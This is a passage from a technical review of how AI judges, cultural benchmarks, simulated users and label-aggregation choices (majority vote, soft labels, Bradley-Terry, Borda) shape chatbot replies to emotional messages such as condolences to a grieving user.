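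In *HEART*, the AI judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. A panel of AI judges may therefore appear to reach a consensus when its members only share a habit. *HEART* used mostly English conversations and Western norms of support, so it doesn't show how the judges would do in other languages and cultures. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second on the benchmark.

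An AI judge can be reliable on average but poor at judging what matters most to a particular user. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the AI judge's median agreement with experts was as high as the experts' agreement with one another. But its kappa with the experts was only 0.17 on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. Dismissing emotions is the fault closest to the insensitive remarks that bereaved parents recalled in the interviews described earlier.

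### Tests of emotion across countries

To judge a reply, an AI judge needs some idea of what the user feels, which may depend on where the user lives. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 questions that ask how someone would feel in a particular situation, without using emotion words. At least five people in each of six countries answered each question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The countries' majority answers matched least often between Germany and India, on 29% of questions, and most often between Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, on 55%.

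The researchers then gave the questions to language models, telling each model which country it lived in. GPT-4 often gave the same answer for every country.

| How would you feel if… | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | GPT-4, for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you did not tip the waiter? | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| someone insulted someone's religion? | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | anger |
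| your parents arranged your marriage without asking you? | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | anger |

GPT-4 matched the majority answer 65% of the time for Mexico when asked in Spanish, but 40% for India in either English or Hindi. No model exceeded 41% for India. The small model Ministral-8B had the highest score in the study, 72% on the German questions. "Neutral" was an especially common answer in Germany, so a model that often answers "neutral" could score well there even if it had learned little about the country.

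Prompting in the user's language did not reliably help. For Ethiopia, GPT-4 scored 54% in English and 29% in Amharic. Naming the country did help, raising GPT-4's score on the Hindi prompts by 21 percentage points. An AI judge that sees only a message in Hindi may therefore need the author's country added to its prompt.

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a larger and deliberately harder test, CEDAR, which covers 14 emotions and seven languages. They used three language models to predict how speakers of each language would feel in thousands of everyday scenes, and kept the scenes for which the predictions differed between languages. At least five native speakers then labelled each scene, and the majority vote set the correct label. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best both on text alone, averaging 47.3%, and on scenes with pictures, averaging 41.1%.

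Models predicted intense emotions such as surprise and anger too often, and calmer ones such as contentment and embarrassment too rarely. On the Japanese text, they fell about 20 percentage points short in the group made up of sadness and embarrassment. Gemma 3 27B was right 30.5% of the time on Japanese scenes with pictures when prompted in Japanese, compared with 44.1% when prompted in English and 39.3% in Arabic. An AI judge with these tendencies might read a quietly grieving Japanese user as more agitated than she is, and reward a reply that doesn't suit her.

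A score of 47% is hard to judge. Guessing among 14 emotions would give about 7%, but native speakers would not score 100% either, because anyone who disagreed with the majority would be marked wrong. The test may also omit the cultural differences that language models are worst at predicting, because a scene never reached the human annotators if cultures differ over it in a way that none of the three models predicted. Both tests used models older than the best of late 2026, which may do better.

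### Cultural tests of reward models

CuLEmo and CEDAR test whether models can name an emotion, but a reward model has to recognise a fitting reply. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this for ten cultures. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the appropriate reply from four. The researchers produced the appropriate replies by giving strong language models a relevant cultural reference, and the wrong ones by giving models a reference that didn't match.

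The best reward model averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Values were the hardest subject, and scores on it varied most between cultures. To see what the scores depended on, the researchers edited replies from three of the cultures. Some edits changed the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name. Others kept the fact but removed the name, rephrased the reply or translated it. The best reward models' scores changed mostly when the fact changed, while the weaker models' scores depended more on the wording. A policy trained on one of the weaker models could raise its reward by mentioning the user's culture without learning anything about it.

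Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to write down criteria for a culturally suitable reply before judging. This raised a small model's score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. They also trained policies with 17 different reward models. Policies trained with reward models that scored higher on CARB tended to do better on other cultural tests. The reward models' scores on a translated general-purpose benchmark did not predict how well the policies did on those tests.

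In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for cultural norms. They collected about 1,600 norms and used a team of AI agents to turn them into 4,192 social situations from 19 cultures, without stating the norms. Language models wrote replies to these situations, and an AI evaluator that was given the relevant norm scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on them.

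In one situation, a German worker receives a farewell gift from colleagues, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models gave the higher score to a reply that recommended thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private, which is polite but breaks the norm. The CRISP reward model rated a reply that recommended opening it on the spot higher.

Yuan and colleagues had language models write 16 replies to each situation and used reward models to choose one. The larger CRISP model's choices scored 3.92 on average, compared with 3.60 for random choices and 3.83 for those of the best general reward model, which was more than 17 times as large. Training with the CRISP reward raised a policy's score from 3.27 to 3.69, and adding a second reward for reasoning from the right norm raised it to 3.86. On a separate benchmark, CultureForest, training with the CRISP reward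 alone raised the same policy's score from 56.2 to 57.6, while training with a general reward model lowered it to 24.0.

The CultureForest result is more persuasive because it uses its own scoring method. On the main test, an AI evaluator given the relevant norm scores the responses, using the same procedure that produced the training data, though people agreed with that evaluator about as well as they agreed with each other.

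These methods are better suited to norms about gifts than to responses to grief. The norms come from existing collections, one of them entirely about food, and the evaluator applies a single norm to each situation. If a developer added the norm that Germans acknowledge a mourner's loss instead of cheering them up, the reward model would favour N for every German. Yet most of the Germans who imagined receiving sympathy cards never chose a mournful one. A cultural reward model can therefore avoid applying an American norm to a German user and still impose a German norm that the user doesn't share. Yuan and colleagues warn that their data may simplify varied practices and caution against using the reward model to stereotype people.

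### Simulated users

A simulated user plays the person who receives the reply, whereas lay raters, experts and AI judges assess it as observers. The reward comes from how the simulated person supposedly feels afterwards.

*RLVER*, from a team at Tencent, trains a small language model this way. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. It receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, drawn from 500 scenarios about matters such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. After each reply, the simulated user works out how the reply made the character feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The conversation ends when the character's emotional goal is met, when the score drops to zero, or after ten turns. If e_T is the emotion score at the end, the reward for the whole conversation is

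r = e_T / 100.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy towards conversations with higher final scores. The policy's instructions set a similar goal, which is to improve a friend's mood or become closer to that friend.

The best version raised the model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The model came to rely much more on praise and on what the paper calls deep empathy, while advice remained rare. But DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. The paper calls the emotion score "verifiable" because people can trace the reasoning behind it. That reasoning can still be wrong about how a person would feel, although earlier work found that the score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire.

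The team also tried training with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less about feelings and needs and accepted fewer of the model's approaches. The best model scored 66.4 after this training, instead of 79.2. Even when tested on reserved users, it scored 44.7, against 59.6 for the model trained on more open ones. The paper attributes this to reserved users giving a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on expressive characters, but the resulting chatbot could have had hardly any practice with people who show little emotion.

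Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, use a simpler reward in a system that searches a database and makes bookings for people. At each turn, the system generates several possible responses. A simulated user reacts to each with a message and one of seven labels: neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited or satisfied. A function M turns a positive emotion into +1, a neutral one into 0 and a negative one into −1. The reward for a response is

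r = ( M(e) − average of M ) / standard deviation of M,

where e is the emotion that follows the response, and the average and standard deviation are taken over all the responses sampled for that turn. Suppose four responses leave the user satisfied, satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied. M gives 1, 1, 0 and −1, and the rewards are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The system learns to avoid the response that left the user neutral, because others did better.

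With this reward alone, the simulated users' average sentiment rose from 0.327 to 0.404, but the share of tasks completed fell from 54.4% to 49.0% as the system got more of the information wrong. Adding a reward for completing the task raised completion to 58.0%, with sentiment at 0.352. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different language model, the emotional reward alone slightly improved task completion, so pleasing users and completing tasks don't always conflict.

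For bookings, this way of scoring emotion is reasonable, since a dissatisfied customer is usually dissatisfied with the service. It means something else when a user is grieving. Leaving aside the adjustment for other responses, the expected reward for a reply y is

average of M = Pr(positive emotion after y) − Pr(negative emotion after y).

Suppose that after P the mourner feels something positive 60% of the time and something negative 20% of the time, while after N the figures are 10% and 60%. P earns 0.4 and N earns −0.5. The formula omits the mourner's own judgement of the two replies, gᵢ in the earlier notation. Someone who cries on reading N, and is grateful to have been able to, counts as a failure. In effect, M treats every user as strongly wanting to avoid negative feelings, the trait on which Americans scored higher than Germans. M is also based only on the user's next message, so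 a reply that hurts now and helps next week still earns −1.

*RLVER* is more flexible because its simulated users have goals. A developer could write a mourner who wants to talk about the loss and whose emotion score rises when the policy lets him. The reward would then favour N for that character. But the developer has to think of such a mourner, and DeepSeek-V3 has to predict his reactions. If he is Japanese, this is the kind of task on which no model in CEDAR matched native speakers' majority labels even half the time.

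## Training on majority labels

The simplest way to handle disagreement between raters is to remove it before training. Öhman and colleagues name majority voting, filtering and adjudication as the usual methods, with voting the most common.

### Voting, filtering and adjudication

Majority voting, which reduces the grief example to "P is better", needs a rule for ties. When Fang and colleagues prepared four sets of preference data, they counted a "tie" as half a vote for each reply. They then discarded any pair with equal votes, so the reward model's training data left out the most evenly disputed pairs.

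If raters can mark several emotions, a developer can take a separate majority vote on each. Ohman and Koufakou print the labels for a Hemingway passage that ends "First you borrow. Then you beg." One annotator marked fear, sadness and trust, another marked disgust, and the third marked anticipation, joy and trust. Trust is the only emotion that two of the three marked, so a classifier trained on the majority label would learn that these lines about begging express only trust.

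Filtering removes items on which raters disagree. The strict version keeps only unanimous items, while milder versions drop only the most disputed ones. Nvidia's original release of HelpSteer2, a widely used set of preference data, left out samples with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the full set of about 12,000 pairs and found that annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of them. Filtering also makes the labelling look more reliable than it was. *AffectNet*, which introduced a collection of facial images, reported much closer agreement on how pleasant an expression was when the comparison included only images that annotators had assigned the same emotion. Öhman and colleagues point out that the higher agreement applies only to those images.

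In adjudication, an expert decides each disputed item. An expert can catch things that a panel misses, such as the replies endorsing a user's account that lay raters often failed to notice. But the expert also has a response norm, and that one norm then determines the label for every disputed item.

### The case for a single label

The best argument for voting is that it removes careless mistakes. Suppose P really is the better reply for everyone, and each rater has a 30% chance of choosing N through inattention. With a panel of three, the majority is wrong only if at least two people slip, which has a probability of

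3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

With five raters the figure is 16.3%, and with eleven it is 7.8%. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. A developer can get a dependable label from fallible raters if they make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not.

A single label is also easy to audit. If someone complains that a chatbot tried to cheer up a mourner, the developer can find the comparison, count the votes and have new raters judge it. Testing is simple too, because there is one answer to check the model against.

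Some decisions need a yes or no even when annotators disagree, such as whether a chatbot should show a helpline number. Ohman and Koufakou found that an emotion classifier trained on yes-or-no targets made slightly better yes-or-no predictions than classifiers trained on vote shares. Its F1, averaged over eight emotions, was 0.616, compared with 0.589 for plain vote shares and 0.607 for vote shares weighted by intensity. But its probabilities reflected the annotators' disagreement less well.

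This result supports firm targets, but it doesn't test majority voting, because Ohman and Koufakou counted an emotion as present if any annotator had marked it. The passage about begging therefore received six emotions instead of one. The differences also come from a single training run on one novel. Even a developer who needs a yes or a no doesn't have to set the threshold at half the votes. If three raters in ten see despair in a message, that may be enough to justify showing the helpline.

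### Larger panels and a consistent minority

Now suppose the 30% who choose N mean it and would choose it again next week. Voting then removes a sincere preference by the same arithmetic that removes careless mistakes. The table gives the label that results when a developer draws random panels from the raters in the grief example. Any adjudicator decides only the split panels and always favours the same reply.

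| Method | Label is P | Label is N | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Majority of 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Majority of 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Unanimous panels of 3 only | 34.3% | 2.7% | 63.0% |
| Panel of 3, adjudicator favours P | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Panel of 3, adjudicator favours N | 34.3% | 65.7% | 0% |

Hiring more raters makes N rarer in the training data, although just as many people want it. Filtering reduces N's share to 7.3% of the remaining labels, lower than when eleven raters vote. It also removes most of the comparisons about grief while keeping those on which everyone agrees, so the reward model gets the least guidance where people disagree most. With adjudication, N's share ranges from 2.7% to 65.7%, depending on how one person thinks the bereaved should be consoled.

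These shares affect the chatbot through the reward margin. If the developer has many comparisons like this one, each judged by a different panel, and the reward model treats them all alike, Bradley-Terry training produces the margin that predicts the share of labels for P. This margin is log(0.784 / 0.216), or about 1.29, for panels of three, 1.64 for panels of five, and 2.47 for panels of eleven. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a mourner receiving P rather than N by about 13, 26 and 139 respectively. A developer who pays for more raters to be careful can therefore make the chatbot much less likely to offer N.

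### When every label is P

If all 100 raters vote on every comparison, P always wins. No finite margin then minimises the loss. Write m for the margin between P and N. The loss on one comparison, and its slope, are

L(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and dL/dm = −(1 − σ(m)).

The slope is negative for every m, so raising the margin always reduces the loss. At a margin of 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose P 73% of the time, which is close to the true 70%, but the slope is still −0.27, so training keeps raising the margin. At a margin of 4, the model predicts 98% and the slope is −0.018. The slope gets closer to zero but never becomes positive, because there are no labels for N. Training therefore turns a 70–30 split into near certainty. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a model can reach a target probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward.

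Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that as the margin grows without limit, the probability of the losing reply falls to zero whatever the value of β. The penalty that should keep the policy close to the original model stops working. They add that small samples can cause this by accident. If 80% of people prefer one reply, three random raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and the data will then show no disagreement. Majority voting removes the record of disagreement from every disputed pair.

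In practice, margins stay finite because developers stop training early or penalise large scores, and because a reward model can't adjust its score for one pair without affecting others. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this imperfect fit protects ordinary RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection because it has no separate reward model. But *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) still describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure, and adds a penalty that keeps the best margin finite.

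Experiments show a similar but less extreme effect. Fang and colleagues found larger margins in reward models trained on majority labels than in those trained on vote shares. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, then measured the gap between its scores for two replies. The gap averaged 1.57 when annotators had agreed on the better reply and 1.22 when they had disagreed. When different annotators strongly preferred different replies, it averaged 1.34, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Voting isn't the only cause, because reward models trained on every individual annotation also treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones.

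### Mistakes and different standards

Voting is sound when there is one right answer and raters' errors are independent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts this assumption into a formula. It gives each recorded choice a weight w between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the choice matches the true preference rather than its opposite. A choice with a weight of 1 counts in full, as in ordinary DPO. At 0.5 it carries no information, and below 0.5 training treats it as evidence for the other reply. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable and lowers the weights of those that don't fit.

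That makes sense for a careless click, but a sincere vote from group B may not fit the pattern either. In the extreme case, training would treat a sincere vote for N as a vote for P.

When raters disagree because of stable group differences rather than random mistakes, a majority vote overrules the same people every time instead of overruling each rater occasionally. In the grief example, 23 of the 30 raters in group B chose N, but a vote of the whole pool would go against them on every similar message. The result also depends on whom the developer recruits. With 10% of group A and 77% of group B preferring N, N wins only if group B makes up more than 60% of the pool.

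Majority voting can fail even when there is a right answer, because people make the same mistakes. If most lay raters mistake a dismissive remark for an understanding one, adding more raters makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote.

In ordinary chatbot tasks, annotators' mistakes seem to explain a minority of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues sampled disputed pairs of replies from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and assigned each pair one or more causes. Reply length contributed to the disagreement in 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 38% of the MultiPref pairs. Faults in a reply, which some annotators may have missed, contributed in 24% and 14%. The researchers judged the causes themselves. Neither dataset is specifically about emotional support, where the proportions could differ.

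### Confident errors about hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied what a model learns from votes on disputed cases, though their cases concern hate speech, not emotion. They used HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 were boundary cases, where the workers split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and none chose "normal".

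A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts on which the workers had agreed and 58% of the disputed ones. When it got a boundary case wrong, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a classifier trained on vote shares and 0.50 for one with a separate output for each annotator. The researchers conclude that voting presents a disputed judgement as a fact and that models trained on the resulting labels become overconfident.

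The evidence for overconfidence is suggestive but incomplete. The classifier with separate outputs averages the answers of 106 simulated annotators, which lowers its confidence even if each answer has high confidence. It was also less accurate than the other classifiers on disputed posts, and the study reports confidence only for errors. A stronger test would compare confidence with accuracy across all the boundary cases.

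The researchers also tested whether the boundary disagreements came from carelessness. HateXplain's workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who labelled a boundary post differently, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. On average, the highlights of pairs who disagreed on the label overlapped no less than those of pairs who agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the workers read the posts alike but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. This is plausible, although a careless worker might also highlight an obvious slur. The researchers acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate different standards from noise.

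They offer the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis, since they tested one dataset and one family of language models, BERT. A test on emotional replies could start with condolences, because raters also apply different standards when judging whether the same words comfort a mourner or brush the grief aside.

### Acceptable replies that lose the vote

A vote between replies doesn't record whether the losing reply was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies and three judges. The judges marked each reply as acceptable or not and explained why, rather than choosing a winner. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the replies. Keeping only the most accepted reply would discard the other acceptable ones,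 a loss the researchers call preference-validity compression.

One prompt concerned a village proverb. All three judges accepted a reply with practical advice, and two of them also accepted a reply that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. If a developer kept only the winning reply, the chatbot would lose a reading of the speaker's feelings that most of the judges found acceptable. This loss can be large. The third reply in each set came first for only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it for 73. For 41% of the prompts, replies tied for the most support and an arbitrary rule decided the winner.

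The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. The judges accepted 65% of all the replies they saw, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that the judges saw different merits in different replies. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. An ordinary reward model scores every reply, so a close runner-up could score nearly as well as the winner unless training on majority labels widens the gap between their scores.

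For the bereaved user, it matters a good deal whether raters could also have accepted the reply they didn't choose. The 70 raters who chose P may have thought N almost as good, and the 30 who chose N may have been content with P. A mourner who would have preferred N then loses little by getting P. But if those 30 found P hurtful, training towards it would hurt people like them for the sake of a slight preference among the rest. The label is "P is better" in both cases, and adding raters would not distinguish them. A developer would have to ask raters whether they could accept each reply, as well as which one they prefer.

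## Training on soft labels

A developer can train the reward model on the split between raters instead of on the majority's choice. In the grief comparison, 70 raters preferred P and 30 preferred N, so the label is 0.7 for P and 0.3 for N. The reward model can then record the disagreement, but a chatbot trained on its scores may still almost never write N.

### Losses for emotion labels and preferences

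Take an emotion classifier that has to choose one category. Let p_c be the share of annotators who chose category c, and q_c the probability the model gives it. The soft-label loss is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = − Σ p_c log q_c.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that the cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the votes, p, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence from p to the model's prediction, q. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. A majority label sets p to 1 for a single category, so the model minimizes the loss by predicting that category with certainty.

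If annotators can mark several emotions, the shares don't have to add up to one. Ohman and Koufakou treat each emotion k as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = − Σ [ p_k log q_k + (1 − p_k) log(1 − q_k) ].

For the Hemingway passage about borrowing and begging, the target is 2/3 for trust and 1/3 each for anticipation, disgust, fear, joy and sadness.

For preferences, let p be the share of raters who chose P and m the reward margin between P and N. Then

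L(m) = − p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), with slope dL/dm = σ(m) − p.

The margin grew without limit when every label was P, but the votes for N now stop it where σ(m) = p, which gives m = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847. A developer who enters the 100 judgements as separate comparisons gets the same margin, because the average loss over those comparisons is L(m) with p = 0.7.

### Do soft labels improve calibration?

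Here, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match the annotators' vote shares. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers to judge the logical relation between two sentences, the politeness of a text, and the contents of ambiguous photographs. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence from the vote shares on all three tasks. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its figures work out to 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on sentence pairs and barely changed on the other two tasks.

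Ohman and Koufakou scored their classifiers against the vote shares in the Hemingway annotations. The classifier trained on yes-or-no targets had a loss of 0.681. Training on the vote shares lowered the loss to 0.577, and weighting them by intensity lowered it to 0.548. Some of that gap is expected, because yes-or-no targets based on a single vote train the model to predict more emotion than the vote shares contain.

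Soft labels may help mainly by making a model less confident, which a developer could do without collecting extra votes. Label smoothing, for example, takes the same small amount of probability from every item's majority label and spreads it over the other categories. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that soft-label studies often leave out a comparison with label smoothing. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of annotators' severity ratings for cyberbullying comments, recalibrating a model trained on majority labels improved its Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.294 to 0.182. That closed about half the gap to the best score any model could reach.

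Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, did include label smoothing. About 50 people labelled each photograph in their data. The middle column below is the soft-label loss on new images, where lower is better. The last column is the correlation across images between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement.

| Training labels | Loss against vote shares | Correlation with disagreement |
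|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.29 |
| Majority label with smoothing | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| Soft label | 0.510 | 0.39 |

Smoothing achieved almost half of the improvement in loss, but it made the model worse at identifying the images on which people disagree. A developer needs people's votes to train a model to do that. Consistent with this, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels clearly improved the match with the votes on images that people label differently, but mostly made little difference on other images.

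Expected calibration error, the usual test, can hide the benefit of training on soft labels because it generally compares a model's confidence with the majority label. If annotators split 62–25–13 and the model gives the first answer 62%, the model is scored as underconfident even though it has matched the annotators exactly.

### Sampling one annotator at a time

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried drawing one annotator's label for each image at the start of each pass through the data and training on that label alone. In ten passes over the grief comparison, this method would use P about seven times and N about three. The average loss over many draws is the soft-label loss, so both methods have the same target. The only difference is that sampling adds randomness, most of it where annotators disagree.

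With all the votes, the two methods performed about equally, with losses of 0.505 for sampling and 0.510 for soft labels. Sampling did better when votes were scarce, with losses of 0.560 against 0.586 at five votes per image and 0.549 against 0.579 at ten. Three versions of the sampling method beat soft labels at all four numbers of votes tested. Each setting had only five training runs, too few for any one comparison to be significant after correction for multiple tests.

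A likely reason is that a few votes estimate the true split poorly. If the true split is 70–30, the closest five raters can come is 60–40 or 80–20, and soft-label training may fit that wrong figure too closely. Emotion datasets often have only three votes per text, so the problem matters there, though nobody has shown that the result carries over from photographs. The labels also have to keep changing during training. When the researchers kept each drawn label for 50 passes, the loss rose to 0.669.

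### Three vote patterns behind one soft label

Vote shares leave out some of what the annotators did, however a developer uses them in training. Öhman and colleagues give three patterns of votes that produce the same soft label, 2/3 for fear and 1/3 for anticipation.

| Pattern | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both emotions at once | fear and anticipation | fear | no emotion |
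| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation |
| Missing answer | fear and anticipation | fear | left blank |

Suppose the text is a message from someone waiting for a biopsy result. In the first pattern, one annotator thinks the writer feels both emotions, so a reply could reasonably mention both. In the second, the annotators disagree about which emotion the writer feels, and nobody thinks the writer feels both. The third pattern gives the same soft label as the others only if the developer counts the blank as "no emotion". Leaving the blank out changes the soft label to 1 for fear and 1/2 for anticipation.

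Intensity ratings have a similar problem. An average of "moderate fear" can come from annotators who all see moderate fear, or from some who see none and others who see a lot. Öhman and colleagues consider soft labels a real improvement on majority labels, but don't think they explain why people disagreed.

### From vote shares to replies

The next loss of information happens when the developer trains the policy. Putting the margin log(0.7 / 0.3) into the earlier formula for the best policy gives

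π\*(P) / π\*(N) = [ π₀(P) / π₀(N) ] · (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for both RLHF and DPO. If the starting model is equally likely to produce P and N, the odds of P to N after training are 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often a mourner would receive N, with the majority vote of three random raters for comparison.

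| β | N with soft labels | N with majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.0003% |

At β = 1, the policy gives P 70% of the time, as often as the raters choose it. At β = 0.1, it gives P 99.98% of the time, and only about one mourner in 4,800 receives N. Training on the majority vote reduces this to one in 400,000, but no user would notice the difference. N would keep a 30% share at β = 0.1 only if the raters were split 52–48. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model can produce a chatbot that almost never gives the response the minority prefers.

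Even β = 1 reproduces the vote only if the starting model is equally likely to write P and N. If it writes P four times as often as N, the trained policy writes P about 90% of the time. With no penalty, training eliminates the losing reply even when the vote is split 51–49, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. The paper proposes a different penalty that makes the policy's probabilities match those implied by the reward model.

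Slocum and colleagues propose another remedy. The KL penalty does two jobs, since it keeps the policy's replies likely under the starting model and also keeps them varied. They give each job its own coefficient:

maximise: average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many replies. H(π, π₀) is high when the policy writes replies that the starting model rarely would. Standard training sets α = β. For two replies, the best policy is now proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the mourner gets P about 70% of the time, and the starting model has little influence.

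In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method gave more varied replies at the same quality than raising the temperature of a DPO model did. But quality fell as α grew, and the best results came from values between standard training and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the data caused the decline. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training set, and if much of that disagreement was carelessness, exaggerating the majority view removes mistakes. A policy that writes N 30% of the time also gives it to mourners at random, rather than to those who want it.

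### Why a single score behaves like a Borda count

With two replies, the fitted margin reproduces the vote. With three or more, one score per reply usually can't reproduce all the votes, and the reward model has to compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what kind of compromise it is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. Given unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of replies and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count:

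Borda(y) = average, over the other replies z, of Pr(y preferred to z).

The voting rule of the same name dates from the 18th century. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero for every reply, which means that

Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ Pr(y preferred to z),

where both sums run over all replies z, and a reply compared with itself counts as one half. The left side rises with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

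A third reply, C, acknowledges the loss and then mentions one good memory. Suppose 70 raters rank the replies P, C, N, and the other 30 rank them C, N, P.

| Reply | Preferred to P | Preferred to C | Preferred to N | Borda count | Borda count with a second N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 30% | – | 100% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| N | 30% | 0% | – | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The best-fitting scores are about 1.82 for P, 1.66 for C and 0 for N. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 86% of raters prefer P to N and 54% prefer P to C, but the actual share is 70% in both cases. A reward model trained on exact vote shares may therefore still fail to reproduce them.

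In the last column, the data also include a slightly reworded copy of N, which every rater ranks next to the original. C overtakes P, even though no rater's preferences have changed. With β at 0.1 and a starting model indifferent between the replies, the chatbot would go from writing P five times as often as C to writing C 14 times as often as P. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common in such data because language models tend to phrase the same answer in many ways. Training on majority labels instead ranks replies by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a reply wins. P wins all of its contests with or without the duplicate, so majority labels are the more stable choice in this example.

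The survey also notes that Borda favours broadly acceptable replies over ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose, and that critics think it rewards blandness. A mourner might welcome C, which gives each camp something. But Borda could also reward general sympathy that would fit almost any conversation.

Like majority labels, soft labels omit how much a reply matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on users' comparisons of replies teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, although the information is only a small nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

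### Reward models with a mean and a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each reply a range of scores. In one version, the worth of a reply varies between raters along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

Pr(P preferred to N) = Φ( (μ_P − μ_N) / √(s_P² + s_N²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A close vote can now mean either that two replies are about equally good or that raters differ widely in how they value them. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels, which allows for two separate camps where a bell curve has only one peak.

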